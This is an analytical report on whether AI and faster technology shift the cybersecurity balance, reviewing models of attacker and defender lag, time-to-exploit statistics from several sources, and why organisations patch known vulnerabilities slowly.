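Suppose attackers take 3 months to learn each new generation of technology and defenders take 12, giving attackers a 9-month head start. If a new generation arrives every 36 months, attackers are one generation ahead for a quarter of the time and level for the rest, an average lead of 0.25 generations. If one arrives every 6 months, they are one generation ahead half the time and two ahead the other half, an average lead of 1.5. Neither side's learning time has changed, so the larger lead comes entirely from the faster pace of change.

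This effect comes purely from the pace of change. If new generations stopped arriving, attackers would lose their lead within 12 months, once defenders had mastered the last one. But in Lohn's model, a freeze would change nothing, because the tools and the number of attempts would stay the same.

In this formula, a faster pace only multiplies an existing difference in adaptation lag. If both sides need 12 months to adapt, the lead is zero however fast new generations arrive. If defenders need 3 months and attackers need 12, as might happen where one company can update every device at once, faster change helps defenders. If faster technology also helps people learn, so that both lags shrink in proportion to T, the lead stays the same. For example, if T = 6, attackers adapt in half a month and defenders adapt in 2 months, the lead is still 0.25.

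The formula makes three simplifications. It counts every generation as equally useful to attackers, although some inventions don't help them. It doesn't let defenders skip a generation, as a company might by moving straight from an old server room to the cloud, and skipping would shorten the lead. It also keeps D at 12 months even when overlapping generations overload the same staff, although the overload would lengthen the lead.

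### When repairs fall behind

*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) models that kind of overload for software flaws. In the model, developers keep adding undiscovered flaws to an organization's software, and people with AI tools find a certain share of them in each period. The discovered flaws that need action join a backlog, and a team with limited capacity repairs them. If flaws join the backlog faster than the team can repair them over the long run, the backlog grows without limit.

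The backlog also becomes more dangerous when findings arrive faster than people can assess them, because sorting gets worse and serious flaws wait behind trivial ones. Attackers may write exploits faster too, which lengthens the time that every flaw in the queue is exposed.

In the model, faster searching and faster writing of software have quite different effects. Suppose developers add 10 flaws a month to a pool of 1,000. If searchers find 1 percent of the pool each month, they also find 10, and a team that can repair 20 keeps up easily. If a new tool lets searchers find 10 percent a month, they find almost 100 in the first month, and the backlog grows to about 580 over 22 months. But as the pool shrinks, the number of new findings falls back toward the 10 a month that developers add. The team catches up after seven and a half years, or after a little over two if it can repair 40 a month.

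If developers were adding 25 flaws a month, the team that repairs 20 would never catch up, with or without the new tool. In Faghani's terms, better searching causes a temporary shock, while continuous development sets a floor under the number of new findings. A single jump in capability therefore creates a long but temporary problem. The problem is permanent only if developers keep introducing flaws faster than the team can fix them, which depends on how fast the defended software changes. Freezing the software would end the problem because developers would stop adding flaws.

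Faghani also simulates 260 connected systems in which a break-in can spread from one to another. In a network with a few highly connected hubs, adding repair capacity reduced risk more than weakening the connections, although the paper suggests that dividing up a network can limit the damage more than faster repairs do. When searching was eight times faster than normal, the risk score was 0.66 with doubled repair capacity, 0.83 with connections 60 percent weaker, and 0.62 with both.

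The simulation's inputs are all invented, so the figures illustrate the model and are not estimates for any real company. The two sides also don't respond to each other. Attackers don't switch to the organizations with the longest backlogs, and defenders don't change their plans when attacks increase.

### More effort on both sides

Besides saving time, better tools can let attackers and defenders search more thoroughly for undiscovered flaws, which may shift the balance between them even if both sides improve equally. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) study what happens when both sides invest more in this search.

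In their model, a system has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A at random and the defender finds D. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, so the attacker can expect to hold A × (N − D)/N zero-days. With ten flaws, the attacker expects 0.9 zero-days if each side finds one, 2.5 if each finds five, 0.9 if each finds nine, and none if each finds all ten. Equal growth in effort therefore helps attackers until each side finds half the flaws, and helps defenders after that.

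In Anderson's story, Paddy finds one bug a year and Brian finds 10,000 out of a million, which puts them near the beginning of this curve. If both become ten times as productive, Paddy can expect to have about 9 bugs that Brian has missed. At fifty times he can expect 25, and at a hundred times he has none, because Brian has found them all.

In this model, the number of zero-days depends on the level of capability, meaning how much searching both sides have done, and not on how recently their tools improved. If progress stopped in the middle of the curve, attackers would keep their advantage, so defenders would do better to get through the middle quickly, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model of extinction risk.

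Defenders eventually benefit only if they can find nearly every flaw. Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that nobody adds new flaws during the search, that the two sides find flaws independently, and that twice the effort finds twice as many flaws until none are left. They show that assuming independence is unfavorable to defenders. If both sides use similar automated tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, leaving attackers with fewer that defenders have missed.

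The assumption that the supply of flaws is limited is more doubtful. Lohn and Jackson compare two ways of searching for flaws. Simple fuzzing, which means feeding altered inputs to a program until it crashes, slows down so fast that after ten weeks it has found at least 99 percent of the flaws it ever will. When a crowd of people searches for rewards, the rate of discovery falls slowly enough that the total has no limit in the formula, and searching ten times faster finds roughly four times as many flaws in the same period.

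Lohn and Jackson conclude that tools that only work faster should help defenders, who can find all the flaws those tools are able to detect before releasing their software. More creative tools that keep finding new kinds of flaw could leave both sides in the part of the curve that favors attackers.

Equal improvements on both sides can also cancel out, as they do in Lohn and Jackson's model of phishing. An attacker sends messages to an organization, hoping that someone clicks before anyone raises the alarm. At an ordinary click rate of 3 percent, the best campaign succeeds undetected 28 percent of the time. If AI writes messages that 30 percent of people click on, that rises to 84 percent. If automatic filters also improve, catching a quarter of the messages instead of 1 percent, the success rate falls back to 28 percent. The two effects match only because Lohn and Jackson chose a filter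 that good, which they admit may be optimistic.

Garfinkel and Dafoe also treat a flaw as gone once the defender has found it, so their model leaves out n-days such as React2Shell. Their "defender" stands for everyone with an interest in fixing the software. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* points out that the later, favorable part of the curve matters only if companies invest in defense. A company that doesn't will stay at the beginning of the curve while attackers move along it.

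## Are flaws being exploited sooner after they become known?

The models in the previous section depend heavily on how long attackers need to turn a known flaw into an attack. Several organizations measure that time, and most report that it has been getting shorter, but they disagree about how long it is. The published figures for 2025 include minus seven, zero, five and 120 days.

### Mandiant's average

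The best-known series comes from Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates computer break-ins. It gives the average number of days from the patch to the first known attack, counting only flaws that attackers are known to have used. The series begins with flaws exploited in 2018 and 2019, which Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan (2020) studied for the company. Duo's *Time-to-Exploit* gives the figures up to 2022, and Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the two most recent.

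| Years | Average time-to-exploit |
|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 63 days |
| 2020–early 2021 | 44 days |
| 2021–2022 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 | −7 days (estimate) |

Mandiant seems to have counted in the same way since at least 2021, so a change of definition probably doesn't explain the negative average. According to Duo, the 2021–2022 average already included attacks that came before disclosure. Seven of the 246 flaws in that sample had no patch, and Mandiant stopped counting time for them at the end of the year. Had it not done so, the average would have been 20 days instead of 32. Counting for longer can lower the average only if time before a patch counts as negative. For 2023, Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* also describes the measure as the time to exploit a flaw before or after its patch.

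A few cases can also easily move this average. The seven flaws were 3 percent of the sample and changed it by 12 days.

Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's annual report, takes the −7 to mean that exploitation is "routinely occurring before a patch is even released". That is fair for the flaws Mandiant tracks, because most of them are zero-days, including 97 of the 138 in its 2023 sample. But the average can't show it by itself. If attackers exploited nine flaws ten days after the patch and a tenth 160 days before it, the average would also be −7. Some zero-day attacks do last that long. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite a 2012 study of 18 such attacks, which went on for an average of 312 days before disclosure.

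The average time-to-exploit can also fall when software companies take longer to release patches. If attackers start using a flaw on March 1, its time-to-exploit is −9 days if the patch comes out on March 10 and −29 days if it comes out on March 30, even though the attackers acted no differently. This may partly explain why the average fell from 44 days to 32 between 2020 and 2022. The share of zero-days barely changed, and Mandiant thought attackers might have become slightly slower to exploit n-days. If so, the fall came from zero-days, because attackers started earlier, patches came later, or investigators got better at tracing the first attack.

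The average also depends on the mix of zero-days and n-days. Zero-days made up 62 percent of the 2021–2022 sample and 70 percent of the 2023 sample. Suppose, for illustration, that attackers used zero-days an average of 20 days before the patch in both periods. They must then have taken an average of about 117 days to exploit n-days in 2021–2022 for the overall average to be 32 days. With the 2023 mix and the same timing for each kind of attack, the overall average would have been 21 days. On these assumptions, the change in mix explains about 11 days of the 27-day fall in the average.

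The mix of zero-days and other exploited flaws does not explain the later fall from 5 days to −7. Google Threat Intelligence Group counted 90 zero-days out of the 127 exploited flaws that Google recorded in 2025. That is 71 percent, almost the same share as in 2023.

### Why other measurements give different answers

Rapid7 (2026) measures the time from a flaw's publication to its listing in CISA's KEV catalog, for flaws of high or critical severity. The median fell from 8.5 days to 5.0 in a year, and the mean fell from 61.0 days to 28.5. The mean is much higher than the median because a few flaws reach the catalog long after publication. The gap was even larger in a study cited by Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, where the median time until someone published exploit code was 2 days and the mean was 91.

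Rapid7 measures the time from a flaw's announcement to its listing by CISA, so its figure would also fall if CISA became quicker at adding flaws. Rapid7 and Mandiant also count zero-days differently. If attackers began using a flaw two months before it was announced and patched, and CISA listed it two days after the announcement, Rapid7 would count 2 days and Mandiant about −60.

Rapid7 has used a different measure in the past. TechTarget reports that in the company's review of 2022, the median time from disclosure to exploitation was one day. Comparing that figure with the newer ones would misleadingly suggest that attackers had become five times slower.

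The Zero Day Clock, which combines 3,549 flaw-exploit pairs from ten sources, shows the steepest decline. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) gives its median time from disclosure to exploit as 771 days for 2018, 68 for 2021, 5.3 for 2023 and zero for 2025. The share of flaws with an exploit at or before disclosure rose from 19 percent to 54 percent. A curve fitted to the data predicts a median of one day by 2028, but the measured median had already reached zero in 2025, so the curve is not much use as a forecast.

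*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) uses the catalog of the security company VulnCheck, which is much longer than CISA's. The median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. But a smaller share of flaws had evidence of exploitation on or before the day of publication, down from 28.9 percent to 23.4 percent.

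| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Patch | First known attack | Mean of −7 days |
| Rapid7 | Publication | CISA listing | Median of 5.0 days, mean of 28.5 |
| Zero Day Clock | Disclosure | Exploit | Median of 0 days |
| Garrity | Publication | First evidence of exploitation | Median of 80 days |

These samples all leave out the great majority of flaws, which nobody is known to have exploited. They also differ in which attacks they include. VulnCheck added 495 exploited flaws to its catalog in the first six months of 2026, while Google recorded 141 in the first eight months. VulnCheck also runs decoy machines with real flaws in them, where it saw attacks on 61 of the 495 flaws. CISA had listed only 12 of those 61.

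A third of VulnCheck's 495 flaws were in content management systems, the programs that run many websites, and many of these were in add-ons for WordPress. The number of exploited flaws in the catalog rose sharply from 2024. Garrity links the rise to WordPress monitoring companies, which had begun to register many more flaws in add-ons. More thorough reporting can therefore raise the count even if exploitation has not increased.

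### Flaws that attackers have not reached yet

Data on recent flaws also leave out slow attacks that haven't happened yet, a problem statisticians call right-censoring. Suppose attackers exploit three flaws 10, 100 and 800 days after disclosure. The average is 303 days, but one year after disclosure only the first two attacks have happened, and their average is 55 days. An analyst who compared a year-old group of flaws with an old group that followed the same pattern would wrongly conclude that attackers had become more than five times faster.

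The Zero Day Clock's first figure shows how much this can matter. Half of the exploited flaws from 2018 took at least 771 days to be exploited. Even in December 2026, no flaw published in 2025 is much more than 700 days old, so none can yet have taken that long. Some of the fall in the median from 771 days to zero would therefore have appeared whatever attackers did. Censoring probably can't explain all of it, because the median had already fallen to 68 days for flaws from 2021, and late attacks on those flaws have had years to appear.

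The remedy is to track every flaw for the same length of time and ignore any exploitation after that. In the example, attackers exploit two of the three flaws in each group within a year, so the apparent speed-up disappears.

Mandiant's n-day figures allow a rough version of this comparison. Of the 93 n-days in its 2021–2022 sample, attackers first exploited 29 within a month and 23 after more than six months. Of the 41 n-days from 2023, CPO Magazine reports that attackers exploited 56 percent (23 flaws) within a month and only two after more than six months. The later study had less time to catch slow attacks. *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024), a post by one of Google's community managers, gives its publication date as October 2024, when a flaw from December 2023 had been public for only about ten months.

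Leaving out n-days first exploited after more than six months makes the groups more comparable. Among the rest, the share exploited within a month rose from 29 of 70 (41 percent) to 23 of 39 (59 percent). This suggests that attackers got faster, but by less than the averages imply. The samples are small, and chance alone would produce a difference this large roughly one time in thirteen.

Garrity's median has a different problem, because he groups flaws by when the evidence of exploitation appeared, regardless of when the flaws were published. Suppose that attackers exploit one of the flaws published each month after 1 month and another after 12 months. This month's attacks then involve one flaw of each age, and the average is 6.5 months. If the number of published flaws has doubled over the past year, and the number exploited has doubled with it, this month's attacks involve two flaws that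 are 1 month old and one that is 12 months old. The average falls to 4.7 months, although attackers are no faster.

Garrity found that 45 percent more flaws were published in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months. This growth probably explains some of the fall from 120 days to 80, because a faster flow of new flaws can make attackers look quicker even when their methods have not changed.

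Garrity also counts flaws exploited within 31 days of publication, which largely avoids both problems. He found about 200 among those published in the first half of 2026, against 194 in his 2025 comparison and 196 in the 2024 one. The latest count may grow a little as more evidence arrives. So far, attackers don't seem to be exploiting many more flaws in the first month, and the flaws they do exploit are a shrinking share of all those published.

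### Google's study of 2025 and 2026

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) examined disclosures and attacks from January 2025 to August 2026. The number of flaws disclosed each month rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. According to Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, Google saw attackers use only one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026. Even so, Google recorded more exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 than in all of 2025, and the number of exploited flaws it rated high-risk rose from 28 to 75.

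Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, reports that exploited flaws rose from an average of 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 in 2026, while zero-days rose from 8 to 11. The remainder, n-days, nearly tripled from about 2.5 a month to 7 and account for more than half of the increase. Zero-days jumped to 22 in August, so an average of 11 over eight months implies only about nine a month before then. It is too early to tell whether August was an outlier or the start of a rise.

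Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to compare patched software with older versions, and to turn announcements and sample exploits into working attacks. This would fit the pattern, since those tasks help attackers exploit n-days but not zero-days.

If n-days keep growing as a share of attacks, Mandiant's average could stop falling even while attackers speed up. Suppose attackers exploit zero-days 20 days before the patch in both years, but cut their time for n-days from 60 days after the patch to 30. With Google's counts of zero-days and n-days, the average would be about −1 day in both years, even though users would have half as long to install a patch.

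Google also looked at flaws that AI systems had probably discovered. Half of them could let an attacker run programs remotely on the target machine, compared with 26 percent of other flaws. Google thinks this is largely because researchers point their AI systems at important software. An AI system from the company Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was using it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups were doing so within a week. Attackers moved faster on React2Shell, a flaw found by a human researcher, which they were trying to exploit within hours.

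Attackers don't seem to exploit AI-found flaws unusually often. Garrity identified 1,061 of them and found evidence of exploitation for 14, or 1.3 percent, about the same as for flaws in general. Many of these flaws are recent, so the number exploited may grow. Google calls the exploitation of AI-found flaws an early indicator rather than an established trend.

### How often did the attack really come before the fix?

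Answering this requires knowing when a flaw became known and when it was first exploited, but public records rarely include both dates. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy had both for only 590 of the exploited flaws they collected.

They then set aside 135 flaws whose exploitation date fell on a day when a catalog added a large batch. CISA, for instance, listed 287 flaws on November 3, 2021, because its catalog opened that day. They also set aside 89 flaws for which both events had the same date and the records did not show which came first, leaving 366. The patch evidence came first for 307 of these, and the exploitation evidence came first for 59, by a median of 7.6 days.

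Attacks came before the fix in 16 percent of the cases these records could settle, while Mandiant classed 70 percent of its 2023 flaws as zero-days. These results conflict less than they appear to, because a catalog usually lists a flaw some time after the first attack. Many of the 307 could therefore have been attacked before the patch, even though they were listed after it. The records can also err in the other direction. For 42 of the 59, the patch date was the day Red Hat, which distributes a version of the Linux operating system, released its own package. The original developers may have fixed the flaw earlier, sometimes by months. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy conclude that the recorded interval is neither a minimum nor a maximum for the true one.

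In their first attempt, one data feed had recorded the publication of exploit code as an attack, and this error produced 40 percent of their exploitation dates. When they corrected it, the number of flaws apparently exploited before disclosure fell from 458 to 86. Where the attack seemed to come first, the median delay from exploitation to patch fell from 39.5 days to 10.6. The same mistake could affect any series that combines many feeds, including the Zero Day Clock.

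Mandiant has better information about some attacks, because its staff investigate break-ins and Google tracks many groups of attackers. But it also relies partly on reports published by others, which often give no date for the first attack, or only a month or quarter. Its zero-day counts are good evidence that attackers often attack before a fix exists, at least in the cases that professional investigators see, but the exact average is much less reliable.

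### Does a shorter time mean that attackers are winning?

Healey and Jain (2025), in *Are Cyber Defenders Winning?*, read the fall in Mandiant's average as a possible sign of better defense. If companies patch faster, a known flaw loses its value sooner, so attackers have to use it quickly or find new ones. They would also expect a shift toward zero-days, and there is some evidence of one. A joint statement by the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Most of 2023’s Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days*, reports that more than half of the most frequently exploited flaws in 2023 were first exploited as zero-days, up from less than half in 2022.

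The exposure window, the time between a flaw's exploitation and its patching, can shrink even as attacks come sooner, if patching speeds up more. Healey and Jain cite Cobalt, a security-testing company, which found that the median time to fix serious flaws fell from 112 days in 2017 to 37 days. Mandiant's average time-to-exploit fell from 63 days to 5 over a similar period. If both figures described the same systems, the window would have shrunk from 49 days (112 minus 63) to 32. The figures cover different systems, so the comparison shows only that such a decrease is possible.

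A shorter time to exploitation doesn't show that defenders caused the change. Attackers also have reason to hurry if other attackers are after the same victims. A zero-day attack is hard to explain as a race against patching, because there is no patch to install yet.

Time-to-exploit also measures only how long the first attacker takes, so it can fall when there are more attackers. Suppose a group needs 60 days on average to exploit a flaw and is equally likely to succeed on any day. If ten such groups work separately, the first will succeed after an average of 6 days. Mandiant's average would fall by 90 percent, although no group had become faster. Help Net Security reports that Google began tracking more than 660 new groups of attackers in 2025, bringing the total to over 5,000. Some of that growth comes from better detection, but a larger number of attackers probably explains part of the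 fall. That is bad for defenders, but it isn't a result of rapid technological change.

Most break-ins do not start with a software flaw, so time-to-exploit figures do not cover them. Exploits were the way in for 32 percent of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025. Rapid7 found that the most common route was a valid account with weak or missing multi-factor authentication, at 43.9 percent.

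The decline also began before AI could write exploits. According to TechTarget, Rapid7 found that attackers exploited 56 percent of the 2022 flaws it studied within a week of disclosure, and the increases TechTarget reports imply about 50 percent in 2021 and 30 percent in 2020. ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022. According to Mayoral-Vilches, researchers did not show until April 2024 that an AI agent using GPT-4 could exploit 87 percent of a set of 15 known flaws when given the public descriptions, and 7 percent without them.

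By then, most of the fall in Mandiant's average had happened. It dropped by 70 days between 2018 and 2025, 58 of them by the end of 2023. Kutscher did not consider even 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. AI may explain some of the increase in n-day attacks in 2026, but the earlier fall in the average must have other causes.

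## Are defenders getting slower, or do they have more to patch?

How long organizations are exposed to a flaw depends on patch latency as well as time-to-exploit, and a large recent survey suggests that patch latency is getting longer. For the 2026 edition of its Data Breach Investigations Report, a yearly study of computer break-ins, Verizon examined how more than 13,000 organizations had dealt with flaws in CISA's KEV catalog. According to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*, the organizations fully fixed only 26 percent of these flaws, down from 38 percent the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43, and the median organization had 16 of these flaws to deal with, up from 11.

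Over the same period, exploited flaws overtook stolen passwords as the most common way into a network, for the first time in the 19 years of Verizon's study. They were the way in for 31 percent of the breaches Verizon studied, up from 20 percent. The newest AI models can't be the cause. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) points out that the data run from November 2024 to October 2025, before the models of 2026 made flaws much easier to find. Verizon blames the slower patching on the growing number of flaws.

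The rise from 32 days to 43 may overstate the change. According to GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, the previous year's edition gave a median of 32 days for edge devices (machines such as firewalls that sit between a company's network and the internet) and 38 days for all KEV flaws. SecurityWeek also ties the 32 days to edge devices. If they are right, the comparable increase is 5 days instead of 11.

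The figure for "fully" fixed flaws also seems to depend on how many machines are affected. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that organizations partly fixed another 58 percent of the flaws and left 16 percent alone, which suggests that a flaw counts as fully fixed only when an organization has repaired every affected machine. Suppose, for illustration, that each machine gets its patch at a random time, with a median of nine days. On average, the last of 10 affected machines gets its patch after about 38 days and the last of 20 after about 47 days, although nobody has become slower at patching any of them.

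### The survival curve

Qualys, which sells vulnerability scanning and automated patching, supplied many of the records behind Verizon's study. Its paper *The Broken Physics of Remediation* analyzes 1.01 billion of them, covering four years up to October 2025. Each record tracks one KEV flaw on one machine.

Average repair times leave out flaws that nobody has repaired. If a company patches eight of its ten machines after five days and never touches the other two, its average is five days. A survival curve avoids this by showing the share of all cases still open after a given number of days. For this company, the curve falls to 20 percent and stays there.

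The table shows how many cases were still open at various times after CISA listed the flaw, in percent.

| Days after KEV listing | Year to Oct. 2022 | Year to Oct. 2023 | Year to Oct. 2024 | Year to Oct. 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 61.5 | 70.7 | 60.0 | 68.1 |
| 28 | 44.6 | 34.8 | 27.0 | 35.0 |
| 91 | 32.4 | 19.4 | 14.6 | 20.6 |
| 182 | 25.8 | 11.7 | 9.2 | 13.4 |
| 364 | 18.0 | 7.3 | 5.1 | 9.0 |

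Defenders did best in 2024, then slipped back to roughly their 2023 level. Yet among the cases they repaired, the median time from detection to repair was nine days in both 2024 and 2025. Abbasi's *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* compares defenders to an engine that ran at the same speed while the load grew. The number of cases rose by 78 percent in a year, from 296 million to 527 million, while completed repairs rose by 68 percent. Cases still open when the records ended more than quadrupled, from 10.7 million to 47.1 million.

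### Slower repairs or a longer queue?

The nine-day median doesn't show that repairs were as fast as before, because it leaves out unrepaired flaws, and there were more of those in 2025. Including them would probably raise the median by only a day or two. The drop in average repair time from 32 days to 24 may not be a real improvement, because the slowest repairs of 2025 flaws haven't happened yet. Recent averages of time-to-exploit have the same problem.

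A better test is to measure from different starting points. Measured from the KEV listing, the share of cases still open after a week rose by 8.1 points between 2024 and 2025. Measured from the day a scanner first found the flaw on the machine, it rose by only 1.9 points, from 58.3 to 60.2 percent. Once defenders knew a machine had the flaw, they were almost as quick in the first week as in 2024.

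Most of the 8.1-point difference already existed on the day of the listing, when 80 percent of cases were open in 2024 and 86 percent in 2025. Defenders repaired 30 percent more cases before the listing in 2025 than in 2024, but the total number of cases grew faster, so the share repaired early fell from 16.6 to 12.1 percent. Defenders may also have had less time to patch before the listing, because flaws reached CISA's catalog sooner after publication, according to Rapid7's figures.

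Cases did close more slowly after the first week. The share of cases open on the day of listing that were still open four weeks later rose from 34 percent in 2024 to 41 percent in 2025. An overloaded team would produce this pattern if it fixed the flaws it chose to work on as quickly as before and left the others waiting. But so would a shift toward equipment that is harder to patch, and Qualys doesn't break down the yearly curves by type of equipment.

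It is also uncertain how much more defenders have to patch. Part of the growth in Qualys's records comes from scanning more machines, and a thousand more laptops that update themselves add hardly any work. Verizon's count of flaws per organization is a better measure, and it rose by 45 percent. That increase may not have continued. Atkinson's *Security Stagflation* reports a mid-2026 analysis by FIRST, an association of security response teams. FIRST expected about 66,000 newly published flaws in 2026, far more than it had forecast in February. But only about 7 percent were in the KEV catalog or had an estimated chance of exploitation above 10 percent, and the number that organizations urgently needed to patch had stayed nearly flat.

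The evidence for 2025 therefore points mainly to defenders having more to patch, rather than getting slower. The two explanations can't be separated completely, because a longer backlog delays the average repair even if each repair takes the same amount of work.

Verizon's lead author, Alex Pinto, thinks that defenders can't go much faster. "We have reached the speed of light," he said, according to IT Brew's *By the numbers*. His evidence is that organizations repair at best 30 to 40 percent of KEV cases in the first week after detection, a share that has barely moved in four years. But when attackers exploited a flaw in FortiManager, a program that controls a company's firewalls, even the slowest industries fixed it in about a week on average, according to Tenable, another scanning company. Organizations can evidently hurry for one emergency, though Pinto may well be right that they can't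 do it for all 16 of the year's flaws with their present methods.

### Patching in the past

Older studies suggest that patching was even slower in the past. In *Security Holes... Who Cares?* (2003), Eric Rescorla repeatedly checked a set of web servers after a serious flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL was announced in July 2002. Two weeks later, more than two-thirds were still vulnerable. Many administrators acted only in September, when a worm (a program that spreads by itself between machines) began using the flaw. In Qualys's 2025 data, 68 percent of cases were unpatched after one week and 35 percent after four, so the share at two weeks was probably lower than in 2002. The comparison is rough, because Qualys's customers pay to know about their flaws.

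*The Attack of the Clones* (Nappa et al., 2015) tracked the patching of programs such as browsers and document readers on 8.4 million computers over five years. When an exploit came out, a median of at most 14 percent of vulnerable computers had the patch. Programs that updated themselves were patched significantly sooner.

Cobalt reports the largest improvement, with its median repair time falling from 112 days to 37. Its figures cover flaws that hired testers found for companies willing to pay for tests, so they are weak evidence about other organizations. Still, all of these figures show long-term improvement, and even in 2025 the share of cases in Qualys's data that were open after a year was half its 2022 level. One bad year is not enough to show that the long improvement has ended.

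### Where the time goes

Patching times vary widely with the type of equipment. Qualys examined 52 exploited flaws for which it knew the date of the first attack. For office computers and the programs on them, the median patching time was usually under 14 days, because companies have automatic tools for updating them. For one flaw in the software that runs Cisco's network equipment, the median was 232 days.

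Someone has to read the announcement and judge how urgent the flaw is. An organization that waits for CISA to list the flaw before acting has already lost days or weeks.

In 2017, Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, failed to find every system it needed to patch. According to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Apache announced a flaw in its Struts software on March 6, the US government warned Equifax, and staff finished patching within days but missed one old web application. Attackers entered through it on May 13 and took records on about 148 million Americans before Equifax shut the application down on July 30. Equifax's patching policy depended on employees knowing which software each application used. An audit years earlier had recommended an accurate inventory and automated patching tools, but Equifax had not implemented the recommendations.

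A flaw can also hide inside other software. Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in a widely used logging component, was hard to fix because companies didn't know which of their programs contained it. A security manager quoted by CPO Magazine argues that speed was never the real obstacle. Companies that restricted what their servers could send out to the internet gained time to find the affected programs.

Security staff usually can't patch a server that another department runs, so they have to find the person responsible for it. At Equifax, different executives ran security and operations, and their teams communicated badly.

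A patch can break programs that depend on the software it changes, so staff try it on spare machines first. Old programs and those written in-house need the most testing because nobody else has tried the patch with them.

Updating a firewall or a database may interrupt the business, so companies schedule the work for maintenance windows on certain nights, often after a committee has approved it. A patch that misses one window waits for the next.

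Some equipment can't be patched because it is so old that its maker no longer issues fixes, or because it runs a program that works only with the vulnerable version. The owner has to replace it or protect it in some other way, such as cutting it off from the internet. This may explain why some of the flaws in Verizon's data were only partly fixed.

Equifax wrongly believed it had patched every affected system. Scanning all systems again can reveal such mistakes, but only if the scanner is set to look in the right places.

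The last few machines account for much of the delay. For Spring4Shell, a 2022 flaw in a toolkit for business software, the median repair time was 49 days and the average was 266. Qualys calls the difference a "manual tax", because automatic tools don't reach forgotten servers or laptops that seldom connect to the office.

Attackers often move faster than defenders even when defenders have a head start. Attackers were already using 29 of Qualys's 52 flaws by the day of disclosure. For about 17 of the other 23, the average organization took longer to patch the flaw than attackers took to start exploiting it. For a flaw in Oracle's WebLogic server software, the first attack came 71 days after disclosure and the average repair took 242 days. These figures make defenders look worse than they are, because they compare the first attack anywhere with the average company's repair time, and most companies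 with the WebLogic flaw were not attacked on day 71.

### Which steps can AI shorten?

AI is already good at writing patches. Atkinson describes the 2025 final of a US government competition in which seven AI systems searched 54 million lines of code. They found 54 of the 63 flaws the organizers had planted and 18 real ones, at about $152 per completed task, and wrote patches for 11 of the 18. But in Lohn and Jackson's model, writing patches faster removes little of the total delay.

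Organizations have more to gain from speeding up the search for affected systems. An AI system could read through code and network traffic records to work out which machines use a component, whether attackers can reach them from outside, and who looks after them. Atkinson recommends that organizations measure how quickly they can answer "does this affect us?" separately from how quickly they patch. Each flaw that turns out not to matter can be removed from the patching queue without any downtime.

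AI can also write and run tests, which shortens the testing step but doesn't remove it, because a company has to be confident that the tests cover its own unusual setup. Qualys proposes using the record of earlier updates to decide which new ones a machine may install without human approval. This seems most promising for office computers, where a bad patch affects one person at a time and is easy to undo.

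These tools don't shorten the wait for a maintenance window unless managers trust the tests enough to hold fewer meetings. A company can update a server that must run all day without interruption only if it can afford a second server to take over. For this equipment, Qualys, which sells automation, recommends temporary protection, such as blocking the attack at the network's edge until the patch can be installed. AI helps with the reading and writing steps, but the longest delays are mostly in other steps.

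### The slowest organizations

The average hides the organizations most at risk, which *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* calls trailing-edge. A UK government survey the paper cites found that only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Only 40 percent used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. The patching figure may exaggerate the problem a little, since a small shop whose laptops update themselves may be well patched without a policy.

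Murphy and Stone argue in the paper that neglecting security has been a fairly reasonable choice for such firms. Skilled attackers are scarce, and most firms never attract one. A year without a break-in gives managers no reason to spend more, so they usually wait until after an attack. WannaCry showed how much damage an attack can do when it spreads by itself. In 2017 it locked the files on hundreds of thousands of computers and demanded payment, two months after Microsoft had released the patch. The damage exceeded $4 billion, although the attackers collected only about $250,000.

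The paper predicts that far more of these firms will become worth attacking if AI takes over the attackers' labor. A firm that still takes 200 days to patch would then be more likely to be attacked during that time, so the harm from slow patching can grow even if defenders don't slow down. This argument assumes that skilled labor is what now limits the number of attacks. That is plausible, given how many unpatched systems nobody has attacked, but fear of arrest also holds some attackers back. The paper predicts that AI will weaken that deterrent too, by making attacks harder to trace.

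### Reasons to wait

Installing every patch immediately would close the exposure window as early as possible, but patches can be faulty. Steve Beattie and colleagues studied this trade-off in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (2002). Waiting raises the risk of a break-in but lowers the risk of installing a faulty patch, because other people install it first and its maker withdraws or corrects it if they have trouble. Beattie and colleagues concluded that the best times to patch were 10 and 30 days after release.

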